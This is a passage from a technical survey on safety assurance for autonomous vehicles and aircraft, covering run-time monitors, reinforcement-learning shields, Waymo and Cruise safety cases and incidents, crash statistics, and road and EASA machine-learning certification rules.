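Blending the commands makes the change smoother but does not always stop the back and forth. When a pilot kept pushing the X-62A towards the altitude floor, λ rose and fell repeatedly and the aircraft bobbed. The guardrails also took effect fairly far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

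### Shields and an industry standard

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Designers can discourage accidents by subtracting a penalty from the reward. But if a risky move earns 2 extra points and has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash with a 1,000-point penalty, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so the controller learns to take the risk. A larger penalty reduces such risks but may make the controller too cautious to complete its task.

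A shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions instead. For the robot approaching a wall in steps of 10 metres, the shield removes "go" from the available actions whenever the robot is less than 20 metres away. The robot can explore without crashing, and the shield can stay in place after training. But a controller that never experiences the consequences of "go" near the wall may not learn to avoid that action, and could crash if someone later removes the shield. How best to use shields during training was still an open question when Hobbs and colleagues wrote.

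The standards organisation ASTM International published an industry standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. Hobbs and colleagues describe the first edition as based on Simplex, with the option of several backup functions for different dangers. The 2021 edition covers aircraft more generally and allows other kinds of filter.

Supporters of Simplex want the monitor, the switching logic and the backup to be simple enough to verify thoroughly, because a second monitor added to check the first would itself need checking. The switching logic can be a small state machine, which engineers can check for gaps and conflicts. Using this design does not show that the sensors are accurate or that the vehicle model is right.

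### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

All the monitors described so far check physical conditions, such as distance, altitude or g-force. Equations of motion relate these conditions to a collision, so engineers can prove that a monitor acts in time if its measurements are good enough. A camera-based system also needs a check on whether the image can be trusted. Engineers use detectors of unfamiliar inputs for this, which compare an image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data.

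An unfamiliar scene doesn't always cause a network to misjudge distance, and the network can make errors even in familiar scenes. No equation relates an image's difference from the training images to the error in the distance estimate, so engineers have to measure a detector's performance on examples. The check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet more than halved the calculated chance of a dangerous heading, but it missed some harmful errors and caused a delay on more than one image in six.

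Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 1 percent of familiar images and the camera takes ten images a second. If every rejection triggers the backup, the car brakes needlessly about once every ten seconds. Requiring five rejections in a row would prevent most of these false alarms, but five images take half a second, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres.

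The detection rate also depends on which conditions the engineers test. If a detector catches all of 1,000 independent test images with snow, its true miss rate on such images is probably below 0.3 percent. The test gives no such bound for smoke, or for snow at night. When the detector controls the switch to the backup, the theorem holds only if the detector catches every dangerous error, so a high detection rate is not enough.

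Monitors of physical conditions can still expose some of these problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a study of a robotic arm for removing space debris, in which run-time monitors detected faults that researchers had injected. The monitors also revealed hardware limits that had not appeared in simulation.

### Independent sensors

Engineers can rely less on one uncertain estimate by giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar. Suppose the camera and the radar each overstate the distance dangerously on one approach in 1,000. If the monitor always uses the shorter of the two distances, it fails only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on one approach in a million.

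But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both fail together on about one approach in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Two sensors that share a power supply or a mapping error can also fail together. Engineers therefore need evidence about how often the sensors fail together, which is harder to collect than a failure rate for each sensor.

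Using the shorter distance also makes false alarms more common. If each sensor wrongly reports a close obstacle once in 1,000 approaches, the monitor brakes needlessly on about one approach in 500. Adding a third sensor and using the middle of the three readings makes both kinds of mistake rarer, because two sensors must be wrong at once. If their errors are independent, that happens on about three approaches in a million.

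The monitor must also detect when its sensors have failed, because a backup that acts on wrong data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If the F-16's navigation unit wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The system's designers added hardware and software tests to catch such failures and block the manoeuvre.

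## Driverless cars: safety cases and evidence from driving

A driverless taxi depends on cameras and other sensors, large neural networks, maps, written rules and staff who assist it remotely. No proof covers all of this, so the operator writes a safety case, an argument that the car is safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has published its approach to safety cases and its crash data.

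### From a claim to evidence

A safety case consists of a goal, an argument and evidence, as *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) explains. The goal is a claim about the whole system. The argument breaks that claim into smaller and smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or an inspection to support.

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2023) breaks this down by whether hazards come from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its driving behaviour, or the running of the service. Waymo (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before releasing software, and identifies who makes the release decision. Driving data collected after the release then confirm or contradict the prediction made before it. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the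 Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo also has a procedure, called the Case Credibility Assessment, for judging whether the argument itself is credible.

### One branch: the stopped school bus

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers have to stop. Suppose an operator claims that its cars do not pass a bus in this situation. An illustrative branch of the safety case might look like this:

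| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Tests on recorded and staged encounters | The tests left out some buses, angles or lighting |
| While it detects the signals, the car stays stopped | Formal proof about the decision rules | The proof leaves out a rule that can override them |
| If the main software tries to drive on, a monitor holds the car | Tests with deliberately injected faults | The monitor relies on the same camera network |
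| Remote staff do not send the car past the bus | Training records and audits | One person gives one wrong answer |
| The operator finds and repairs remaining faults quickly | Records from the fleet | Some violations go unnoticed, or the repair is incomplete |

The proof in the second row could be quite simple. Let B mean that the car detects active bus signals, and I that it thinks it is blocking a vehicle with priority. Suppose the software has two rules:

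1. If B, stay stopped.
2. If I, move out of the way.

The rules conflict when B and I are both true. Changing the second rule to "if I and not B" removes the conflict, and an engineer can then prove that the car stays stopped whenever B is true. As with the braking table, evidence that B is true when there is a bus has to come from outside the proof, here from the tests in the first row.

Together, the five claims must also imply the claim above them. None of them covers a bus that switches on its lights when the car is already too close to stop, so the car could still pass a bus even if all five were true. A reviewer has to look for such omissions, as the TCAS II researchers looked for gaps in tables.

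### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Waymo's software had a fault much like the conflict between these two rules. The company describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus.

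If these priorities had been rows in a decision table, a consistency check could have found the conflict before the release. But an engineer might have dismissed it as a false alarm, reasoning that a car cannot block a bus that is not trying to move. Czerny and Heimdahl removed four million potential conflicts from the TCAS II analysis by adding a fact of this kind. Here, the new prediction software would have made the engineer's assumption false, even though neither rule had changed.

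Waymo found the first known case on 22 September while monitoring its fleet. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after that first case. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describe a January violation with a different immediate cause (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent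 its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

The car's question suggests that its software was uncertain about the signals, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo points out that its remote assistance programme passed an independent audit. An audit can show that a company trains and supervises its staff properly, but it cannot rule out wrong answers. A stronger design would keep the car stopped if its own sensors still detected the signals, whatever the agent said, but false alarms would then leave some cars stopped unnecessarily.

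Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer told reporters that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers does not establish that they stop for school buses, or vice versa.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The NTSB's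 investigation is also still open. When it began in January, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Cruise: when the fallback causes the injury

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles per hour.

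Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a light side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the woman was under the car. The failure was therefore in the fallback, which is supposed to make other failures tolerable. A Simplex proof requires the backup controller to be safe from every state in which it may take over. For Cruise, these states included one in which a person was under the car and the software did not recognise it.

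When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated in its recall report that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the fleet had a 61 to 95 percent chance of driving that far without such a crash, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

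The aftermath also showed that a regulator who relies on a company's safety case has to be able to trust the company's account of its failures, and engineering evidence cannot secure that trust. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi service in December 2024.

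### What crash-free driving can show

Suppose that serious failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). This equals 5 percent when λn is about 3, so after n failure-free kilometres the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is

λ ≤ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The same formula applies to encounters, so if a car recognises a stopped bus in all of 3,000 independent tests, the bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day could miss one every two days on average.

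Ghalan and colleagues cite a rate of one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres on an interstate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its operator needs about 3 × 662 million, or 2 billion, kilometres without a fatal crash. If one fatal crash occurs, the requirement rises to 3.1 billion kilometres, because the multiplier increases from 3 to 4.74.

They also cite a much larger figure, 6.62 billion kilometres, for demonstrating an improvement. Over that distance, which is ten times 662 million, a car with the human rate would be expected to have ten fatal crashes, and a car twice as safe would be expected to have five. Because crashes are random, a car with the human rate would have five or fewer 6.7 percent of the time and four or fewer 2.9 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the operator can therefore claim an improvement only with four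 or fewer, which a car twice as safe would achieve 44 percent of the time.

A much safer car therefore has a slightly less than even chance of passing the test after the 6.62 billion kilometres. Doubling the distance would raise the chance to about 79 percent. An operator whose cars were ten times as safe would need far less distance, because they would probably have at most one fatal crash in the first few billion kilometres.

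### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 437 million kilometres (271.3 million miles) without a human driver. Even if none of their crashes had been fatal, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate of fatal crashes would be only one per 146 million kilometres. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide much better statistics. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records for human drivers in the same areas. The expected numbers below follow from its published percentages and differences:

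| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but because 58 were expected, the data are consistent with a true reduction of at least 87 percent if the human figure is right. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with an expected 169.

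The human crash figures need adjusting because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

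Waymo's researchers first published these methods in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises their study of about 56 million miles, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

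The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limitations of the study: Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during that period, and its cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. The airbag data suggest that empty cars explain little of the difference in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injuries.

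This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average driver on city streets. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo's advantage over an attentive driver would be smaller. Outsiders can't make even the basic comparison for other companies, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

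### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The formula 3/n assumes that the same system drove all n kilometres. Waymo pools its miles across software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few for useful statistics and that researchers do the same for other safety technology. Pooling makes sense for estimating the fleet's effect so far, but it is less helpful for predicting how safe the next release will be.

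Waymo's cars had driven well over 50 million driverless miles before the August 2025 release, but those miles could not reveal a fault that the release introduced. Crash statistics could not have revealed it afterwards either, because none of the violations led to a collision.

Starting again from zero after each update would discard too much, since most of the software usually stays the same. Bayesian statistics offers a compromise. Engineers express what they believe about the failure rate before driving as a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the new data. If the prior is an exponential distribution with a mean of one failure per m kilometres, n failure-free kilometres give the bound

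λ ≤ 3/(m + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as m extra kilometres without a failure. Suppose the old software drove a billion kilometres without a fatal crash, and the new version has driven 10 million. The bound depends mostly on how much of the old distance the engineers decide to count:

| Share of old kilometres counted | Upper bound: one fatal crash per |
|---|---|
| All | 337 million km |
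| Half | 170 million km |
| A tenth | 37 million km |
| None | 3.3 million km |

Engineers cannot tell from the new driving data which row is right. They have to justify their choice by other means, such as reviewing what changed or simulating the old and new versions in the same situations.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that an update introduced a fault that would cause a failure every 10 million kilometres. After 30 million kilometres without that failure, the probability that the fault exists falls to about 0.6 percent. A proof that the fault is impossible would bring the probability close to zero before the car drove at all, leaving only the chance that the proof's assumptions are false. But engineers can only write such a proof for a fault they have thought of.

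### A proposal to certify by sampling

Testing a network on images is much faster than driving. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators use such tests to certify AI systems, including automatic emergency brakes. They argue that current laws require an acceptable level of risk without specifying a number or a way to measure it.

Under their proposal, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and describes the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then takes images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, adds random disturbances to each, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the probability that a disturbance causes an error. The developer averages this probability over the images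 and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total does not exceed δ.

The method works without access to the network's internal values, so it can handle networks far too large for a verifier. After an update, the developer can repeat the test without driving any new kilometres. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks in which the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent.

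However, their example sets δ at one failure in a billion hours of operation, which the method could hardly demonstrate. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To bring it down to t with 99 percent confidence, the developer needs

n = ln(100)/(2t²)

images. For t = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images per second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. But the target is also a rate per hour, while the test measures errors per image, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour.

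The assumption of a normal distribution is a bigger problem. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a value six standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of 1,000, the most extreme value usually lies just over three standard deviations away, so testing that sample for normality provides no information about values six standard deviations away. Levy and Perl concede that the guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but dangerous range of disturbances.

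The test starts from images the network gets right, so it also leaves out pedestrians the network misses without any disturbance. In a safety case, the method could support a claim about how well detection withstands glare, but other evidence would have to show that the car detects pedestrians in the first place. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

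### What the road standards require

Four standards shape most safety cases for driverless cars. They were written at different times and for different kinds of failure.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent harm. A high rating requires stricter development and testing. Ghalan and colleagues point out that this approach works best for components whose possible failures engineers can list. A neural network that overlooks a pedestrian may be running as designed, with no malfunction to list. A driverless car also has no driver to prevent the harm.

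ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when everything works as designed. It divides situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires engineers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. A camera blinded by low sun is a known hazard that engineers can test for. They have to search for unknown hazards using road tests and simulation, and the statistics of rare events limit how confident they can be in the results.

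ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It extends the other two standards to the choice and quality of training data, the testing of trained models and monitoring in use. Developers must argue that the AI component meets its safety requirements. Much of that argument rests on data and tests, because the standard does not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

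UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous product and is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of topics that the safety case must either address or explain leaving out. The National Academies describe the safety case as an evolving set of arguments that covers design decisions, risks and tests. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, but it calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds on the road. For the school-bus branch, an indicator could be the number of buses passed per thousand encounters, which would reveal a problem long before the first collision.

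### Rules in the United States, Britain and the UN

US federal law does not require approval of driving software before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. This is why its school-bus investigation of Waymo began after the cars were in service. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the agency opened the case in October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta.

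States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California requires permits, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Early in 2026, members of Congress proposed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government approval before a vehicle can drive itself. The government must set safety principles under which such vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. However, nobody has reliable data on how often careful drivers crash. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi services before then.

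The UN's existing rules on automated driving cover only limited functions, such as keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. A UN working party sent a draft general regulation to a vote scheduled for June 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and demonstrate the vehicle in tests. Countries that apply the regulation would check this evidence before approving the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to report problems after it goes on sale. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and would not be bound by the regulation.

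### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

People who write a safety case know what it has to conclude before they start. Leveson, whose group wrote the TCAS II specification, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports the claim and explain away evidence against it. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case comes from military aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

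A driverless-car company that has spent billions and announced a launch date also has a strong incentive to accept its own safety argument, and a good crash record makes each remaining doubt seem less urgent.

Independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires, is one safeguard. An outside assessor has less at stake in the launch but usually depends on the company for data and payment. Even regulators did not get a full account of the Cruise crash.

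Supporters of safety cases have also developed methods that require authors to write down the doubts that could defeat each claim, often called defeaters, and answer them with evidence. In the school-bus branch, a defeater might be that the car may drive on because its software classifies it as blocking the bus. The authors would then have to show either that this cannot happen or how often it does. Any doubt they cannot resolve stays in the document, where an assessor can see it.

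This makes a known problem harder to ignore, but somebody still has to think of the problem first. After the recall, it was an obvious possibility that a remote agent might answer the question wrongly. But before the August release, few people would have suggested that better predictions of other vehicles' movements could make a car drive past a stopped school bus.

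## Aircraft certification: the rules for machine learning

An American driverless-car company can put new software on the road without federal approval, but an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its aircraft can enter service. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both have detailed software rules based on the assumption that engineers write the code line by line.

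### How regulators approve conventional software

The main standard is DO-178C, which industry committees in the United States and Europe published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a function fails. The answer determines the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must cover |
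|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | one in a billion flight hours | 71 | every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | one in 10 million | 69 | every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | one in 100,000 | 62 | every statement |
| D | Minor | one in 1,000 | 26 | no coverage target |
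| E | None | no limit | 0 | no coverage target |

The failure rates are for large aeroplanes and apply to a whole function, including its hardware. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself, because nobody can test a program for a billion hours. Instead, it requires more checks at higher levels, and someone other than the developer must do more of them.

Much of the work is tracing each requirement to more detailed requirements and then to lines of code, and tracing each line back to a requirement. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

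At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change a decision on its own. For the rule "brake if the sensor is invalid or the obstacle is near", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

The DO-333 supplement lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The method must be sound, and the engineers must justify every assumption. A proof doesn't run any code, so they also need a substitute for measuring coverage. This includes showing specification completeness, which means that the requirements prescribe an output for every input condition. Researchers checked this for TCAS II. The ten ACAS Xu properties would fall far short of it, because they require little or nothing in most encounters.

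Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still mandatory, because a proof about source code cannot show that the program works on that hardware. For the A380, Airbus replaced some tests of small program units with proofs before DO-333 existed.

### One test can cover a whole network

The program that runs an ACAS Xu network needs only a few lines, because every layer repeats the same calculation, and a single encounter runs every line. Apart from controlling its loops, the program only checks whether each result is negative and, if so, replaces it with zero. With 300 units, one encounter will almost certainly produce both negative and positive results, so a single test can achieve the full code coverage that Level A requires.

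If an engineer replaced all 13,305 weights and constants with random numbers, the same test would probably still achieve full coverage, because coverage measures how much of the multiplication code runs and not whether the weights and constants produce the right behaviour.

Tracing code to requirements doesn't show that the weights are correct either. The line of code that multiplies by a weight traces back to a requirement to multiply, which it meets. DO-178C also requires a check that each value in the data engineers load into a program is correct. Engineers can look up every value in a list of runway lengths, but no requirement lets them work out whether a particular weight should be 0.31 or 0.32.

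Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by units instead of lines of code, so that a set of tests covers a network if it activates each unit at least once. A few encounters might cover an ACAS Xu network by this measure, although its units can be active or inactive in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

### What EASA has published, and what is binding

EASA's substitute for tracing and coverage is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence in a trained model by checking its data, its training and its behaviour. How much evidence EASA expects depends on the safety risk and on how much the system leaves to people. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels, starting with Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without any link to decisions. The other three are:

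| Level | What the system does | EASA documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Issue 02, NPA 2025-07, Proposed Issue 03 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Issue 02, NPA 2025-07, Proposed Issue 03 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Proposed Issue 03 |

These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. A Level 1 assistant can still cause a catastrophe if its advice is wrong and the crew has no time to check it.

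Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, applies only to machine learning. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for one design when the existing rules do not fit.

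Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

The rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards binding requirements. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal contains general specifications, and a second proposal is meant to fit them into the rules for particular areas of aviation. The second proposal was planned for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

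In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that under the proposal it will initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version as a controlled change.

In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035, or Level 3 systems that people cannot override before 2050. AI agents have already flown the X-62A, but they did so in a military test programme with safety pilots, which does not need EASA's approval.

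### From declared conditions to the deployed model

Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W.

One example in Issue 02 is a visual landing system, which EASA studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. For a network that finds a runway in a camera image, engineers would first define the operational design domain: the types of runway, the light, the weather, and the distances and angles from which the camera may film. Christensen and colleagues describe two ways to write such a domain for collision avoidance. One lists the permitted range of each network input, and the other describes the world, including the weather and the pilot's reaction time. For the landing camera, only the second is useful, because permitted ranges for pixel values would admit every possible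 image.

The training data must represent that domain. EASA also expects developers to record where the data came from, check their quality, and keep the test data independent of the training data.

Checking every combination of conditions is usually impossible. Ten conditions with five settings each produce almost 10 million combinations. EASA's anticipated method for Issue 02 includes covering all pairs of parameters to show that verification is complete. In this example there are 1,125 pairs of settings, and each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. But those tests might pair low sun with a wet runway, a wet runway with worn markings, and low sun with worn markings, without ever combining all three.

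#### How well will it work on new inputs?

Objective LM-04 in Issue 02 requires "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. One way to calculate such a limit starts from N, the number of different networks that training could have produced. With n independent training examples, there is a 99 percent probability that the error rate on new inputs from the same source exceeds the training error by no more than

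√((ln N + ln 100) / 2n).

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants of 32 bits each, so the number of possible networks, N, is 2^425,760, and ln N is about 295,000. With a million training examples, the limit on the gap between training error and expected error on new data would be 38 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.5 billion examples, even though the network is tiny by modern standards. More refined formulas give tighter limits, but EASA acknowledges in its comments on LM-04 that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

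Test data give a far better bound. Once the weights are fixed, N equals 1, and about 23,000 independent test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. According to Christensen and colleagues, proposed Issue 03 therefore splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for the predicted bound and one for the bound verified afterwards.

One percentage point is still a lot in flight, because a system that processes ten images a second with a 1 percent error rate gets 360 of them wrong every hour. The estimate also holds only if the test images come from the same conditions as the images in service.

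#### Small changes and difficult conditions

Objective LM-12 covers stability across the whole operational design domain, and LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. For the landing camera, a stability check might show that slight noise shifts the estimated runway position by less than a metre. A robustness check might test the effect of glare, a dirty lens or an unusual runway.

Stability is a reasonable requirement for an estimated position but not for every decision. A collision-avoidance system has to switch from advising a left turn to advising a right turn somewhere, and at that boundary a tiny change in the input reverses the advice. Engineers have to decide where such abrupt changes are acceptable.

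#### The model that actually flies

After training, engineers usually convert the model for the aircraft's computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, this can change each one by up to about 0.004. In a unit with 50 inputs of up to 1, the errors can total 0.2, enough to reverse the order of two close scores. EASA therefore repeats the main objectives for the deployed model, under separate numbers such as IMP-11. Evidence about the trained model applies to the deployed one only if the developer can show that the conversion preserved the relevant behaviour.

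The work continues in service. Under the proposed framework, operators have to define performance indicators and watch for deviations.

### What formal proofs can contribute

EASA examined this question with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Their 2023 report uses a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. If the estimate is too long, the bearing could fail before it is replaced.

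Two of the properties in this example, stability and monotonicity, suit a network verifier well. Stability could require, for instance, that a 1 percent change in a vibration reading never changes the estimate by more than ten hours. Monotonicity here means that a worsening damage indicator never lengthens the estimate. Engineers can write both as inequalities without knowing the correct life of any particular bearing. Collins Aerospace turned the problem into a benchmark for the 2022 verification competition.

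The project found uses for formal methods at several stages of learning assurance, from stating requirements precisely to checking the trained and the deployed model. The main obstacle was that the tools could only handle networks of limited size. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2023, so they can now handle larger networks, at least for open-loop properties.

A proof of both properties would not show that the estimates are accurate. A network that always outputs "500 hours" is stable, and its estimate never increases as damage grows. Showing that the estimates are accurate, and that the training data represent the bearings in service, requires measurements of real bearings. Formal proofs can therefore provide strong evidence of stability and robustness, but they cannot replace EASA's data requirements.

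### A Safety Net measured against the objectives

Christensen and colleagues compared their Safety Nets, which store a correction wherever a network disagrees with its table, with the objectives in Issue 02. The third column below sets out what their evidence does not settle:

| Objective | Evidence from checking every grid point | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: bound on generalisation | No disagreement with the table after correction | Whether the nearest grid point gives good advice for the exact measurement |
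| LM-10: verification against requirements | A comparison of every advisory with the table | Whether the table prevents collisions |
| LM-12: stability | A check of every grid point, including edge cases | Jumps in the table between neighbouring points |
| LM-13: robustness | A check of every corner case on the grid | Wrong measurements, and states outside the grid |

The argument for LM-10 is strong because the table gives a required output for every grid point. The specification is therefore complete in the sense of DO-333, which is rare for a learned component.

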